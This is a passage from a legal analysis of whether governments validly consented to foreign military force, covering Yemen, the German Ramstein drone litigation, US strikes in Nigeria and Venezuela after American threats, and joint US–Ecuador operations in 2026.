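Hadi returned to Yemen in September 2015 but spent most of the following years in Saudi Arabia. American strikes on al-Qaida continued, and the United States acknowledged that identifying the right person to ask for consent "can be a complex matter".

On 29 January 2017 American commandos raided a village in central Yemen. Civilians died, including an eight-year-old girl, as did one member of the US Navy's special forces. The *New York Times* reported that Yemen had responded by withdrawing permission for American ground missions, but other reports suggested that Yemeni officials had only expressed reservations. Yemen's embassy in Washington then stated that the government "has not suspended any programs" of counterterrorism with the United States. It added that future operations should "continue to be in consultation with Yemeni Authorities" and include precautions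 to protect civilians.

Just Security's 2018 analysis nevertheless treated the withdrawal as a fact and concluded that later ground raids could be lawful only as self-defence. The embassy's statement is better evidence than the newspaper's report, because it was made publicly on the government's behalf and the report relied on anonymous officials. The statement probably means that Yemen still consented, provided the United States consulted it first. If so, a raid without consultation would have exceeded Yemen's consent, whether or not Yemen had banned ground missions.

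The dispute also mattered because the United States had no obvious alternative to Yemen's consent as a legal basis for its operations against al-Qaida there. It had not sent the Security Council a letter claiming self-defence for them. Just Security's article on the raid asked whether, if Yemen withdrew consent, the United States would call it "unwilling" and continue them anyway. If so, Yemen's consent would never have been necessary.

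By 2018 there was a more basic doubt about whether Hadi was consenting freely. Consent given under duress is invalid, and news reports described him as under effective house arrest in Riyadh, with Saudi Arabia preventing him from going home. Salah al-Sayadi, a minister of state, called for his release and resigned days later.

These reports do not affect the request of March 2015, which Hadi wrote in Aden before Saudi Arabia had any power over him. But they make his later silence poor evidence that he still wanted the Saudi campaign, since someone in Saudi custody could not easily ask Saudi Arabia to stop. This objection applied more strongly to the American strikes, because they needed new approval each time. However, nobody suggested that Saudi Arabia was forcing Hadi to approve attacks on al-Qaida, which he had approved freely since 2012.

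In April 2022 Hadi handed his powers to an eight-member Presidential Leadership Council, chaired by Rashad al-Alimi. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that Saudi Arabia had pushed him to do it. Henderson (2024), in *US and UK Military Strikes in Yemen and the Jus ad Bellum*, describes the council as Yemen's internationally recognized government, while the Houthis control much of the country's territory and population. Iran has accepted a Houthi ambassador, but hardly any other state has treated the movement as Yemen's government.

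When a council governs instead of a president, its members can disagree about consent. In December 2025 al-Alimi, the council's chairman, ordered the troops of the United Arab Emirates, a member of the coalition, to leave Yemen within 24 hours. Four of the council's eight members objected that he could not decide this alone. The Emirates announced that they would withdraw their remaining forces, so nobody had to settle whether the chairman could end Yemen's consent by himself. It is safer for a foreign army in that position to leave, because half a council may not be able to consent to its presence.

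### Three views on helping a government in a civil war

Even if Hadi had the authority to consent on Yemen's behalf, the country was in a civil war, and many lawyers believe that no one can lawfully invite foreign troops into a civil war. They disagree about whether the rule is absolute, and it applies differently to the strikes on al-Qaida than to the war on the Houthis.

Supporters of negative equality, the view that foreign states may help neither a government nor the rebels fighting it, argue that the right of self-determination belongs to a people and not to its government. A people may settle its political future by fighting if necessary, so a government that is losing cannot ask foreigners to reverse the result. One well-established exception is counter-intervention. If another state has already helped the rebels, outsiders may help the government in response, even if the earlier help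 was not serious enough to count as an armed attack.

On this view, the strikes on al-Qaida are hard to justify, because its Yemeni branch, al-Qaida in the Arabian Peninsula, has fought the government and at times held whole towns, so it looks like a party to a civil war. A defender of the rule could answer that the strikes did not decide who would govern Yemen. The Houthis were also fighting al-Qaida, and its losses helped the Houthis as much as Hadi. But that answer depends on the effect and purpose of the strikes, which a flat ban is supposed to make irrelevant.

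On the view Ferro and Ruys favour, the war on the Houthis clearly falls within the rule, so it was unlawful unless it was a counter-intervention against Iran. They accept that Iran's alleged support for the Houthis could have justified some help to Hadi, but they object to the scale of the campaign. The coalition carried out months of air raids, blockaded Yemen by air and sea and sent in ground troops, which far exceeded anything Iran was doing, even if every rumour about Iran was true. It aimed to defeat the Houthis and return Hadi to power rather than to offset Iranian help. They conclude that the campaign was manifestly disproportionate and a serious violation of the ban on force.

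Ferro and Ruys admit that legal writers have paid little attention to whether counter-intervention must be proportionate, and they present their answer mainly as what the law ought to be. Requiring proportionality is sensible, because otherwise one shipment of rifles to a rebel group would permit unlimited military intervention on the government's side. The limit would be hard to apply, though, because states that arm rebels usually conceal how much they send.

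**Help to the government is lawful.** On this view, outsiders may help the recognized government at its request but may never help rebels. Its supporters say it reflects traditional law and point to recent practice, including the interventions in Mali in 2013 and Iraq in 2014. If they are right, the strikes on al-Qaida were lawful as long as Hadi approved them. The Saudi-led campaign was lawful in principle, although the coalition still had to obey the law of armed conflict in each attack.

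The reaction of other states in 2015 seems to support this view. Ferro and Ruys argue instead that states accepted the campaign as a response to Iran. But the coalition's statement to the UN referred to "regional forces" without naming Iran, and when the United States announced its support, it spoke of Yemen's legitimate government and Hadi's request. Their explanation therefore attributes to many states a reason those states did not express. Still, silence about the legal issue is weak evidence that a state believes in a general rule, particularly when most governments had other reasons not to quarrel with Saudi Arabia.

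In their work on France's intervention in Mali, the legal scholars Karine Bannelier-Christakis and Théodore Christakis developed a third view, that whether a government may invite foreign forces depends on the purpose. It may invite them to fight terrorism, for example, but not to win a struggle for power against its own people. The 2011 Rhodes resolution has a similar rule for violence below the level of civil war.

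The purpose test distinguishes the two campaigns most clearly. It permits strikes on al-Qaida, which is under Security Council sanctions, but not the war on the Houthis, because the coalition's declared aim was to stop them from taking power. In his letter, Hadi also asked for help against al-Qaida and ISIL, but Ferro and Ruys note that this request could at most have justified attacks on those groups' strongholds.

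The test has two weaknesses. Governments choose whom to call terrorists, and they change their minds. The United States took the Houthis off its terrorist lists in 2021 and began putting them back in January 2024. A host government can also exploit strikes made for a lawful purpose. In May 2010 an American strike killed Jabir al-Shabwani, the deputy governor of Marib province, who was reportedly on his way to talk to al-Qaida members about surrender. American officials later told the *Wall Street Journal* that they suspected Saleh's government of misleading them to remove a political rival. Deeks raised a related worry in 2014, when reports suggested that American forces might be attacking low-level fighters who threatened Yemen's government more than the United States.

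The purpose test still gives the most defensible result. It explains why almost nobody objected to the strikes on al-Qaida as interference in Yemen's politics, and it preserves the people's right to decide who governs them. But the test is not settled law. States that supported the Saudi-led campaign would have had to condemn it under this test, and they showed no sign of accepting this limit.

### Strikes on the Houthis from 2024

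After the war in Gaza began in October 2023, the Houthis attacked ships in the Red Sea that they said had links to Israel. On 11 January 2024 the United States and the United Kingdom responded by bombing more than 60 targets at 16 places in Yemen, and further strikes followed. Both states claimed self-defence, as the United States had in 2016 when it struck the Houthis for firing on its navy. For the 2024 strikes, they did not rely on the consent of Yemen's recognized government, and there is no public evidence that they asked for it.

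The Presidential Leadership Council blamed the Houthis for the strikes and accused them of dragging Yemen into a conflict. That falls short of consent, because a government can blame its enemy for provoking an attack without agreeing to the attack.

Without consent, the United States and the United Kingdom had to rely on self-defence, and several steps in that argument were disputed. They had to show that the Houthi attacks were serious enough to count as armed attacks, although Henderson finds that by 11 January these had caused little damage and no reported deaths. The Houthis had attacked American and British warships, but nearly all the merchant ships they attacked flew other flags, and the states concerned do not appear to have asked for help. The two governments also emphasized protecting trade, which is not a ground for self-defence. The day before the strikes, the Security Council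 had taken note of states' right to defend their vessels "in accordance with international law", but it did not authorize force, and its members disagreed about what the phrase permitted.

If the council had consented, the United States and the United Kingdom would not have needed to rely on self-defence for strikes on Yemeni soil. Henderson suggests that they may not have sought consent because they thought the recognized government was irrelevant while the Houthis held the territory, or because they assumed that its inability to stop the attacks was enough. He argues that no rule obliges a state to ask for consent, but that the chance of getting it affects whether self-defence is necessary. A state under devastating attack may have no time to ask, but the United States and the United Kingdom had weeks.

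The reasons may also have been political. A formal request would have tied the strikes to one side of Yemen's civil war while the UN was trying to negotiate a peace, and the council might not have wanted to approve Western bombing during the war in Gaza. Whatever the reason, the contrast with 2015 is awkward. Western governments accepted then that a president without control of his country could invite a whole war against the Houthis, but in 2024 two of them did not ask his successors to consent to a much smaller campaign against the same group.

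### The Ramstein litigation

German courts examined Yemen's consent because of an American air base in Germany. On 29 August 2012 a drone strike in Khashamer, a village in the eastern province of Hadramawt, killed a cleric and his cousin, a policeman. According to their relatives, the cleric had preached against al-Qaida the previous Friday, and members of the group had asked for the meeting that the missiles hit. An American court dismissed the family's lawsuit in 2016 because it raised a political question.

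Three Yemenis, two of them living in the village, had meanwhile sued Germany. They argued that the United States could not fly drones over Yemen without a satellite relay station at its Ramstein base, because the curvature of the Earth blocks a direct signal from America. They said Germany's constitution obliged it to protect their right to life by stopping this use of the base. A court in Cologne dismissed the claim in May 2015.

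The Higher Administrative Court in Münster, OVG NRW, partly reversed that decision on 19 March 2019. It held that a state does not breach the ban on force by intervening in another state's internal conflict with the consent of that state's government. It cited the ICJ's *Nicaragua* and Congo judgments and stated no exception for civil wars in that passage. The court was therefore close to the view that help to a government is always permitted, and it treated consensual force as outside the ban rather than as an excused breach. Although President Hadi had by then been living mainly in Riyadh for four years, the judges said in their oral summary that American force against al-Qaida in Yemen was not a violation because it had "the consent of the lawful Yemeni government". Rešlová's *Germany, Germany's Duty of Protection Regarding US Drone Strikes in Yemen* reproduces the summary.

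Even with Yemen's consent, American strikes had to comply with the law of armed conflict. The court accepted that Yemen was in an armed conflict with al-Qaida's local branch, so the United States could target people with a continuous combat function, meaning those whose lasting role was to take part in the fighting. But American officials described a single, potentially worldwide war against al-Qaida and associated forces, which the court said the law of armed conflict does not recognize. The court found weighty indications that at least some American strikes in the claimants' region were unlawful, because the United States did not distinguish carefully enough between fighters and civilian supporters. It also had no evidence of independent investigations into suspicious deaths.

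The court also noted in its written judgment that a state's human rights duties may apply abroad, in particular when the state takes over functions on foreign territory with the host government's agreement. Consent can therefore add to the intervening state's obligations.

The court refused to ban the use of Ramstein for drone strikes, but it ordered Germany to satisfy itself that the strikes complied with international law and, if necessary, to press the United States to comply. GPIL's *Federal Administrative Court rules that the United States may continue to use* (2021) recounts that the 139-page judgment attracted wide attention for its detailed review of American drone warfare. The government appealed, and in November 2020 the Federal Administrative Court in Leipzig overturned the judgment, holding that Germany had done enough and that the claimants had no right to demand more.

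The Federal Constitutional Court rejected their complaint on 15 July 2025. According to the headnotes in *Drohneneinsatz Ramstein* (2026), a German case note, the judges held that Germany has a general mandate to protect fundamental human rights and the core rules of the law of armed conflict, even in cases abroad. That mandate can become a specific duty to a particular person. Newsday (2025) reported that this requires a sufficient connection to German state authority and a serious danger of systematic violations of international law.

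The court did not find such a danger in the American strikes in Yemen, so Germany had not broken the law by failing to monitor them strictly or prevent them (Jones, 2025, *Court rejects German responsibility in Yemen drone case*). The European Center for Constitutional and Human Rights (ECCHR), which supported the claimants, complained in *No responsibility, no consequences* (2025) that the court had "failed to send a strong signal".

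The requirement of systematic violations is hard to meet. The Münster judges had found signs of unlawfulness in some strikes, but a claimant must now show a pattern, usually from information that the United States keeps secret. Yemen's consent does not affect whether the test is met, because the protective duty concerns the right to life and the core rules on targeting, which no Yemeni president could have waived for the people of Khashamer.

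## Nigeria and Venezuela, 2025–2026: consent after threats

In November 2025 President Trump threatened to send American forces into Nigeria. Eight weeks later Nigeria's president approved American missile strikes there. In January 2026 American forces seized Venezuela's president, and in June his successor agreed to an operation in which the United States carried out an air strike. In both countries the United States obtained consent to its strikes after making threats itself, whereas in Yemen any duress on President Hadi came from Saudi Arabia.

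### Articles 51 and 52

Under Article 51 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state's consent to a treaty has no legal effect if someone obtained it through acts or threats against the state's representative. Article 52 covers threats against the state itself, and makes a treaty void if it results from a threat or use of force that violates the principles of the UN Charter. The standard example of both is the meeting in Berlin in March 1939 at which German leaders bullied Czechoslovakia's president, Emil Hácha, through the night and threatened to bomb Prague until he signed a document placing the Czech lands under German protection.

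Article 51 also covers nonviolent threats. The International Law Commission, which drafted the article, meant it to include a threat to ruin an official's career by exposing a private indiscretion.

Both articles cover treaties, but a president may approve an air strike in a phone call. The Commission recommended the treaty rules as guidance for other kinds of consent in its 2001 commentary on state responsibility. The Centre for Community Law, a Nigerian legal organization, applied them to the strikes in Nigeria without arguing why they should apply. Extending the rules makes sense because consent given in a phone call is easier to extort than a treaty that a parliament has to ratify. The United States never ratified the convention, but the ICJ stated in 1973, before the convention came into force, that the rule in Article 52 was general international law.

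Article 52 covers only the threat or use of force. At the conference that adopted the convention, a group of developing states proposed adding economic and political pressure. They dropped the proposal in return for a declaration that condemned such pressure but did not make the resulting treaties void. A powerful state can therefore threaten to cut off aid or impose sanctions and still rely on the consent it gets, although the pressure may break other rules.

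To invalidate consent, a threat of force must also be unlawful. The ICJ said in a 1996 advisory opinion that a threat is unlawful if the force itself would be. A state entitled to strike in self-defence may therefore warn the host that it will do so, and consent given after that warning is valid.

Finally, someone has to prove that the threat produced the consent. In the 1973 case, Iceland suggested that it had accepted a fisheries agreement with Britain under pressure from the Royal Navy. The ICJ agreed that an agreement made under the threat of force is void, but it would not act on a vague accusation without evidence.

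### The strikes in Sokoto

On 1 November 2025 Trump wrote that if Nigeria's government continued to allow the killing of Christians, the United States would stop all aid and might go into the country "guns-a-blazing". He told his defence department to prepare for possible action. Unlike the warning about aid, which was ordinary pressure, this was a threat of force.

That force would almost certainly have been unlawful. Nigeria had not attacked the United States, and experts see little evidence that jihadist groups in the region could attack the American homeland or want to, according to *Why Did the United States Conduct Strikes in Nigeria?*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS. Few states accept that, without the Security Council's approval, one country may invade another to stop killings there.

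On 25 December an American warship in the Gulf of Guinea fired more than a dozen Tomahawk cruise missiles at Sokoto State, in Nigeria's north-west. According to *US airstrikes were a constrained choice for Nigeria*, published by the African research institute ISS Africa, the missiles mainly hit Bauni Forest, a base of the armed group Lakurawa near the border with Niger.

The United States said it had hit Islamic State. CSIS thinks this may be roughly right, because Lakurawa has pledged allegiance to Islamic State's Sahel branch, though it remains largely independent. ISS Africa disagrees and links Lakurawa to a Boko Haram faction that is a rival of Islamic State. Local sources told ISS Africa that more than 100 Lakurawa fighters died, while CSIS estimates that the group has about 200 in total. Lakurawa has since stepped up its attacks on civilians, which would be surprising after such heavy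 losses, so one of those figures may well be wrong.

Something also landed on Jabo, a village with no documented terrorist presence. Nigerian political officials said it was debris, but security officials told ISS Africa that this explanation was damage control for a possible American targeting error. If the United States did aim at Jabo by mistake, Nigeria probably had not approved that strike, unless the mistake came from Nigeria's own intelligence.

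### What Nigeria approved

Nigeria's foreign minister, Yusuf Tuggar, described the approval on television the next morning. According to allAfrica's *Nigeria* (2025), he said he had spoken to the US secretary of state, Marco Rubio, for 19 minutes before the strike. They agreed to ask President Bola Tinubu for his go-ahead, "and he gave it". Tuggar and Rubio spoke again five minutes before the launch. Tinubu had insisted on making clear that the operation was joint and not directed at any religion.

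Trump ignored both conditions in his announcement. He wrote that the United States had launched the strike, did not mention Nigeria's government, and described the targets as terrorists who had been killing "primarily, innocent Christians". His defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, thanked Nigeria for its "support and cooperation", and US Africa Command said it had acted at the request of Nigerian authorities.

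The two governments also differed about who the targets were. Tuggar said that Nigeria had supplied the intelligence, which would normally mean that it knew who was being bombed. But Daniel Bwala, a spokesperson for Tinubu, told Sky News that his government still had to find out whether the missiles had hit Islamic State, Lakurawa or bandits.

The Centre for Community Law concluded that these contradictions raised serious doubt about whether Nigeria had validly consented. It also suggested that error might have invalidated any consent, because the United States was acting on a claim of Christian genocide that Nigeria rejects. The second argument is weak, because two states can agree on an air strike for different reasons. Trump had been making the claim publicly for weeks, so Tinubu knew the American motive when he approved the strike.

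Trump's breach of Nigeria's conditions probably did not invalidate its consent either. The conditions concerned how the two governments presented the operation, and Trump broke them after the missiles had landed. In Graham's view, the host decides whether a breach of its conditions invalidates its consent, and Nigeria did not treat this breach as doing so.

### Whether Tinubu was free to refuse

ISS Africa argues that American threats "left Abuja with few choices". For years Nigeria had accepted foreign training and equipment but not foreign combat operations, a policy it dropped within two months of a threat to invade. If Tinubu had refused and the United States had struck anyway, he would have looked both powerless and indifferent to the victims. According to Tuggar, Tinubu was asked for approval shortly before the launch, so he may have had little time to consider it.

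In allAfrica's *Nigeria*, an interview with the French broadcaster RFI, the Nigerian policy analyst Prince Charles Dickson said that Nigeria had asked for the strikes "on paper", but that it looked to him more like the government was trying to regain control of the story after Washington had acted. The government had not explained the plan to parliament or the public beforehand. Not involving parliament does not affect consent in international law, but it meant that nobody outside the government could establish what choice Tinubu had.

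The argument that Tinubu consented freely rests on Nigeria's own interest in the operation. Nigeria had been fighting armed groups for more than 15 years, and Amnesty International counted at least 10,217 people killed by gunmen in seven states during the government's first two years. When Trump made his threat, Bwala replied that Nigeria would welcome American help if the United States respected its territorial integrity. Tuggar called the December strike "what we have been calling for". A government that wants an operation for its own reasons can still consent to it after the other state has threatened it.

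Nigeria also continued the cooperation. The United States confirmed in February that it had sent troops. On 15 May the two countries announced that they had killed Abu-Bilal al-Minuki, a senior Islamic State commander, and they carried out another operation three days later. American ground forces probably took part in the operation that killed al-Minuki, according to CSIS's *The Killing of Abu-Bilal al-Minuki*. Nigeria's Ministry of Foreign Affairs credited both armed forces with his death in a press release (2026). By June, Nigeria's Defence Headquarters claimed that joint operations had killed more than 200 fighters, according to allAfrica's *Nigeria-U.S. Joint Operations Kill Over 200 Terrorists in North-East* (2026).

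*US withdrew forces from Nigeria after operation against ISIS, AFRICOM chief says* (Defense News, 2026) reported in July that most of the American troops had left and that the United States was now supplying intelligence at Nigeria's request. Nigeria had consented to the operations, but *AFRICOM Says US Pulled Some Troops Out of Nigeria After Joint Ops* (DeCamp, 2026) cited a Drop Site News report that the joint strikes had killed dozens of civilians.

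Later cooperation cannot make coerced consent valid, and a government that still fears an invasion will keep cooperating. In a post that Zeale reproduced, Hegseth traced the May operation back to the threat, recalling Trump's instruction of November 2025 and saying that al-Minuki had been "killing Christians". But an American withdrawal after an agreed operation does not look like the behaviour of a state that is threatening its host with invasion.

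The threat probably influenced Tinubu's decision, but a threat voids consent only if it "procured" that consent. The more workable test is whether the host would have refused without the threat. If any influence were enough, the December consent would be void, but a threatened state could also never validly accept help it wanted from the state that had threatened it. The public evidence does not show that Nigeria would have refused without the threat, so its consent probably stands, although its long-standing objection to foreign combat operations makes this a close case.

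### The strike on Guerrero Flores

On 3 January 2026 American forces attacked Caracas, seized President Nicolás Maduro and his wife, and flew them to New York to face criminal charges. Chatham House's *The US capture of President Nicolás Maduro* (2026) finds no justification in international law for the raid. Trump said "we're going to run the country" until a transition, according to CBS News' *Pete Hegseth says U.S. intervention in Venezuela is "exact opposite" of Iraq*.

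Maduro's vice-president, Delcy Rodríguez, became acting president. She first demanded his release and denounced the raid as a violation of the UN Charter. But Trump said she had promised Rubio, "We'll do whatever you need" (Fortune, 2026). *The Guardian* later reported that she had privately pledged cooperation before the raid. Her government called that report fake, according to the Miami Herald's *Delcy Rodríguez denies report she betrayed Maduro*.

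The next American attack on Venezuelan soil that both governments acknowledged came in June. It killed Héctor Guerrero Flores, the leader of Tren de Aragua, a gang that began in Venezuela and that the United States lists as a terrorist organization. Trump announced an American strike on 12 June. Venezuela's communications ministry called it a "joint operation" in the south-east of Bolívar state. It reported clashes, "specialized technological support" and an exchange of intelligence, according to ARY News' *US-Venezuela operation kills leader of Tren de Aragua gang* (2026).

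Rodríguez was more direct in an interview with TIME (2026) four days later. She said the two countries had combined intelligence and that Venezuelan security forces were on the ground. When the interviewer put it to her that the United States had authorized an air strike, she answered "Yes". She congratulated the officials involved and said the two countries would keep targeting the gang together. Padilla's (2026) report on the interview for Venezuelan state radio, *Operación histórica conjunta entre Venezuela y EE.UU. contra el crimen trasnacional*, described a combined intelligence operation but did not mention an air strike.

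Hegseth went further, saying of Venezuela's government in CBS News' *Transcript* (2026) that "they invited our military in". Rodríguez did not use the word "invited", and her answers came after the strike. But her forces took part, which is good evidence that Venezuela agreed beforehand. She was the acting head of state, so her office was high enough to give consent. Her agreement did not settle whether anyone could lawfully kill a gang leader from the air.

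### Consent after a president's removal

The threats against Rodríguez were more specific than the threat against Nigeria. On 4 January Trump told *The Atlantic* that if she did not do "what's right", she would pay "a very big price, probably bigger than Maduro", who was by then in a New York jail. The South China Morning Post took the threat to include her removal and prosecution. Because the threat was aimed at her personally, it falls within Article 51.

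Article 52 applies too, because the United States had already used force. Rubio said after the raid that the United States would keep "all the options we had before this raid" until Venezuela made changes, according to the White House's *RUBIO* (2026). He added that an oil quarantine would continue. Hegseth later told CBS News that seizing Maduro had "created the conditions" for the partnership with Venezuela's government. He presumably meant to praise Trump's foresight, but a lawyer challenging the consent would quote the remark as evidence that unlawful force produced the invitation.

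However, the threats were five months old by June and did not mention Tren de Aragua. Relations had since changed. Rodríguez told TIME that the two countries had exchanged diplomats, that Trump had approved commercial flights and that American oil companies were returning. She still called the January raid an "attack" and an "invasion", which suggests she could criticize the United States without punishment. Venezuela also had its own reasons to want a gang leader dead or in prison.

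The Heritage Foundation's defense of the raid, *Was Trump's Maduro Operation Illegal?*, stressed that few states recognized Maduro as the lawful president and raised the possibility that nobody could consent for Venezuela. Rodríguez told TIME that she was acting president because she had been Maduro's vice-president. If he was not the lawful president, she had no constitutional claim to succeed him. The United States could still argue that she had authority, but only on the basis that she controlled the country and other states dealt with her as its government.

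### Earlier invitations from installed governments

Soviet troops killed Afghanistan's president, Hafizullah Amin, on 27 December 1979. The Soviet Union replaced him with Babrak Karmal, who had been living in exile, and said the Afghan government had requested the intervention. Amin had asked for Soviet troops several times that year, but he is very unlikely to have agreed to an operation to kill him. Karmal's request could not justify the invasion either, because he had no authority to speak for Afghanistan until the invasion gave him power. In January 1980 the UN General Assembly deplored the intervention by 104 votes to 18, although Karmal's government defended it.

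Vietnam overthrew the Khmer Rouge government of Cambodia in January 1979. Within weeks, the new government signed a treaty that Vietnam used to justify keeping its troops there. Most states refused to accept this, and the UN let the ousted side keep Cambodia's seat through the 1980s, despite the Khmer Rouge's crimes.

In Panama in 1989, the new president, Guillermo Endara, had a better claim to office because he had apparently won an election that the ruling general, Manuel Noriega, annulled. He took his oath on an American base as the invasion began, and the United States said he welcomed it. The General Assembly still deplored the invasion. Chatham House notes that the United States did not formally rely on restoring democracy in Panama, for fear of creating a precedent, and instead made an unconvincing claim of self-defence.

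States have sometimes accepted consent from a government that foreign powers helped to create. In 2004 Iraq's interim government, which the American-led occupation had helped to select, asked the coalition's troops to stay. The Security Council approved the arrangement unanimously and set a timetable for elections. Because the Council was involved, other states did not have to rely on the occupiers' account of what Iraq wanted.

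Rodríguez differs from Karmal in two ways: she was already vice-president, so the United States did not bring her in from outside, and nobody relied on her consent to justify the raid that put her in office. So the Afghan precedent does not show that her later consent was void. An installed government can become independent, and it would be absurd if Venezuela could never again accept American help.

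The consenting government does need to have become independent, however. The ICJ considered a similar problem in its 2019 advisory opinion on the Chagos Islands, which Britain detached from Mauritius in 1965 with the agreement of Mauritian ministers. The Court said there could be no real international agreement when one party was under the other's authority. Venezuela is not a colony, but Trump had said he would run it. If that was true, the United States was in effect consenting to its own air strike. He may have been exaggerating, but Lombardi's *¿Qué deja la operación militar de EEUU en la región más rica* quotes experts who said the June strike had strengthened American "tutelage" over the government in Caracas.

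Just Security's *A Dangerous Legal Loophole* says only that there is "some question" about Venezuela's consent, but the doubt deserves more weight. A government is normally presumed to consent freely, but that presumption is hard to defend when the state relying on the consent has jailed one president and threatened the next. The United States should have to show that Rodríguez could have refused, and it has not done so. Her consent is therefore an unsafe legal basis for the strike, though the evidence does not prove that she agreed out of fear.

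Any later agreement would need the same scrutiny. In early November the two governments were negotiating terms for a possible American military presence, according to Runrun.es' *Rodríguez busca ser indispensable para Trump* (2026). On 18 November Hegseth visited Caracas, and Rodríguez announced that military cooperation, which Hugo Chávez had ended in 2005, was resuming (Chaparro Rincón, *Venezuela y Estados Unidos reanudan la cooperación militar rota por Hugo Chávez*, EFE, 2026). The Spanish news agency EFE also reported that day that Trump had called Venezuela a "new acquisition". If the talks produce a written treaty, the rules on coercion will apply to it directly rather than by analogy.

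### Pressure on Honduras and Mexico

Hegseth told CBS News that governments across the region were "coming to us to work with us". Just Security cites a report that his department intended to press Honduras and Mexico to allow "U.S. boots on the ground and drone strikes" as part of a plan to "normalize an American military presence". Mexico's president, Claudia Sheinbaum, had publicly turned down an American offer of troops in 2025.

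Tariffs, visa bans or cuts in aid would not make Nigeria's or Venezuela's consent void under Article 52, even if they resented giving it. A threat to strike without permission if they refused probably would make it void, unless the United States had a valid claim of self-defence. Threatening to prosecute a minister to obtain a signature could fall under Article 51 even without any mention of force.

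Consent is harder to classify when a government acts out of fear but has received no warning. After January 2026, any government in the region knew what the United States might do to a leader who defied it, but that knowledge alone is unlikely to invalidate its consent. In *Nicaragua*, the ICJ was not satisfied that American military manoeuvres near Nicaragua's borders amounted to a threat of force. A government that wanted to challenge its own consent would need evidence that the United States had threatened it, at least by implication.

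### Challenging consent when the host stays silent

Neither Nigeria nor Venezuela has claimed that its consent was coerced. A coerced government is often the least likely to complain, so its successors may have to. Their predecessor's silence would not bar them. Under Article 45 of the Vienna Convention, a state that has acquiesced in a treaty can no longer challenge it on grounds such as error or fraud, but that rule does not cover coercion. The Commission wanted the coerced state to decide afresh once it was free and on equal terms with the other side. A future Venezuelan government could therefore still contest the June strike, but Rodríguez told TIME that elections would take place when the country was "ready".

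Other states have a more limited right to object. Only the parties to a treaty can use the convention's procedure for challenging it. But under the articles on state responsibility, any state may demand an end to a breach of an obligation owed to the international community as a whole, and the ICJ has said that the ban on aggression is such an obligation. Brazil, for example, could argue that Venezuela's consent was void and the strike therefore unlawful. It could also demand reparation for Venezuela, but not for itself.

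Another state that wanted to challenge Venezuela's consent would struggle to find a court. The United States withdrew its general acceptance of the ICJ's jurisdiction in the 1980s. The ICJ also refuses to decide a case if it would first have to rule on the legal position of a state that is not taking part. In 1995 it dismissed Portugal's case against Australia over East Timor because it would have had to judge Indonesia's conduct there. A case about whether Rodríguez had consented freely would probably fail for the same reason if Venezuela did not take part.

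The United States could veto any Security Council resolution condemning the strike. The General Assembly could still condemn it, as it did the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan while the installed government was defending that invasion. It could also ask the ICJ for an advisory opinion, which does not require the consent of the states concerned. Either step would need a majority of states willing to say that a government's stated consent was not genuine. Relatives of the dead could also petition the Inter-American Commission on Human Rights, which hears complaints against the United States but cannot enforce its findings. They would not have to prove coercion, because even freely given consent by the host state does not remove the victims' right to life.

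## Ecuador, 2026: strikes on criminal groups

In March 2026, Ecuador's president, Daniel Noboa, announced joint military operations with the United States. There is no sign that American threats pushed him into it, so his consent is much harder to fault than Nigeria's or Venezuela's. The legal problem is that Noboa wanted help mainly against criminal gangs, and a government ordinarily may not bomb criminals itself or have another state do it.

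### The referendum and the announcement

For most of the 2010s, Ecuador had one of the lowest murder rates in Latin America. In 2025 it recorded more than 9,200 homicides, or 50.9 per 100,000 people, according to Human Rights Watch's *A Dangerous Partnership*, published in July 2026. Two gangs, Los Choneros and Los Lobos, dominate organized crime in Ecuador, which lies between the world's two largest cocaine producers. In January 2024, after gang members took over a television station and the leader of Los Choneros escaped from prison, Noboa declared an "internal armed conflict" and designated 22 groups as terrorists.

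Ecuador's constitution forbids foreign military bases. Noboa asked voters to lift the ban in November 2025, and 61% refused. The vote showed how little support a permanent American presence would have, but as head of state Noboa could still invite American forces for a particular operation under international law. A ban on bases does not obviously cover a raid or an air strike. Deeks's proposed duty to inquire would have required the United States at least to ask whether Ecuadorian law allowed him to consent.

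An existing agreement gave American personnel legal immunities in Ecuador and let US military aircraft and vehicles move freely there, for purposes such as training and joint work against drug trafficking. This freedom of movement did not include permission to bomb, so the 2026 operations needed separate consent. Noboa made that consent public on 2 March, when he said that Ecuador would carry out joint operations with the United States and other allies throughout the month.

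### San Martín, 1–6 March

San Martín is a settlement of 27 families on the Colombian border. Ecuador's army carried out an operation there in three phases, on 1, 3 and 6 March. The operation's declared target was the Border Commands (Comandos de la Frontera), an armed group of dissidents from the FARC, the guerrilla army that made peace with Colombia's government in 2016.

On 1 March soldiers set fire to two wooden houses whose owners had moved away years earlier.

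On 3 March soldiers landed by helicopter at a farm, seized four Colombian workers and burned several buildings. Two of the men told Human Rights Watch that the soldiers beat and suffocated them, then gave them electric shocks at an army base, pointed an unloaded gun at one of them and pulled the trigger. A forensic expert who reviewed medical records and photographs found the injuries consistent with beatings and restraint by cords. The soldiers released all four before dawn, without charge. Residents said that on 3 March a military aircraft also bombed one of the two houses that soldiers had burned two days before.

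On 6 March the army dropped three munitions on the farm. Ecuador's government called the site a training camp with room for about 50 traffickers. Human Rights Watch concluded that it was a dairy farm. The owner showed researchers his cheese-making equipment on a video call and gave them receipts for cheese he had sold in January and February. A satellite image from the previous October showed cattle in a field. The organization did not report any deaths from the bombing.

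The army answered in a report of 18 May that the Border Commands often use farms as cover. That may be true, but the army did not explain why it thought this farm was a training camp. It also said that soldiers had found a rifle and ammunition during the operation, but according to a police report, the detained men had no weapons. Soldiers had spent part of an afternoon on the farm three days before the bombing, so they had an unusually good chance to find out what it was.

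Neither government has disclosed what the Americans did. Hegseth shared footage of the 6 March strike and wrote, "we are bombing Narco Terrorists on land as well", but Human Rights Watch attributes the strike to Ecuador's army. On 9 March, President Trump reported to Congress that the two countries' forces had "partnered" to strike, acting "at the invitation of, with the consent of, and in partnership with" Ecuador's government. *Report 20260309A* (2026), an entry in the same database that covers Obama's reports on Iraq, classes the claimed legal basis as consent and records no letter to the UN claiming self-defence. The United States was therefore relying only on Ecuador's consent.

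Trump also told Congress that American "ground forces did not come into contact with hostile forces". Just Security's *Did the United States Just Bomb Ecuador?* found this oddly specific and inferred that American aircraft may have done the bombing, since presidents do not usually report a partner's strikes. The inference is reasonable but unproven. The evidence of American planning is firmer. General Francis Donovan, who heads US Southern Command, told senators that American special operations forces had planned the operation with the Ecuadorians to keep any use of force "within our requirements".

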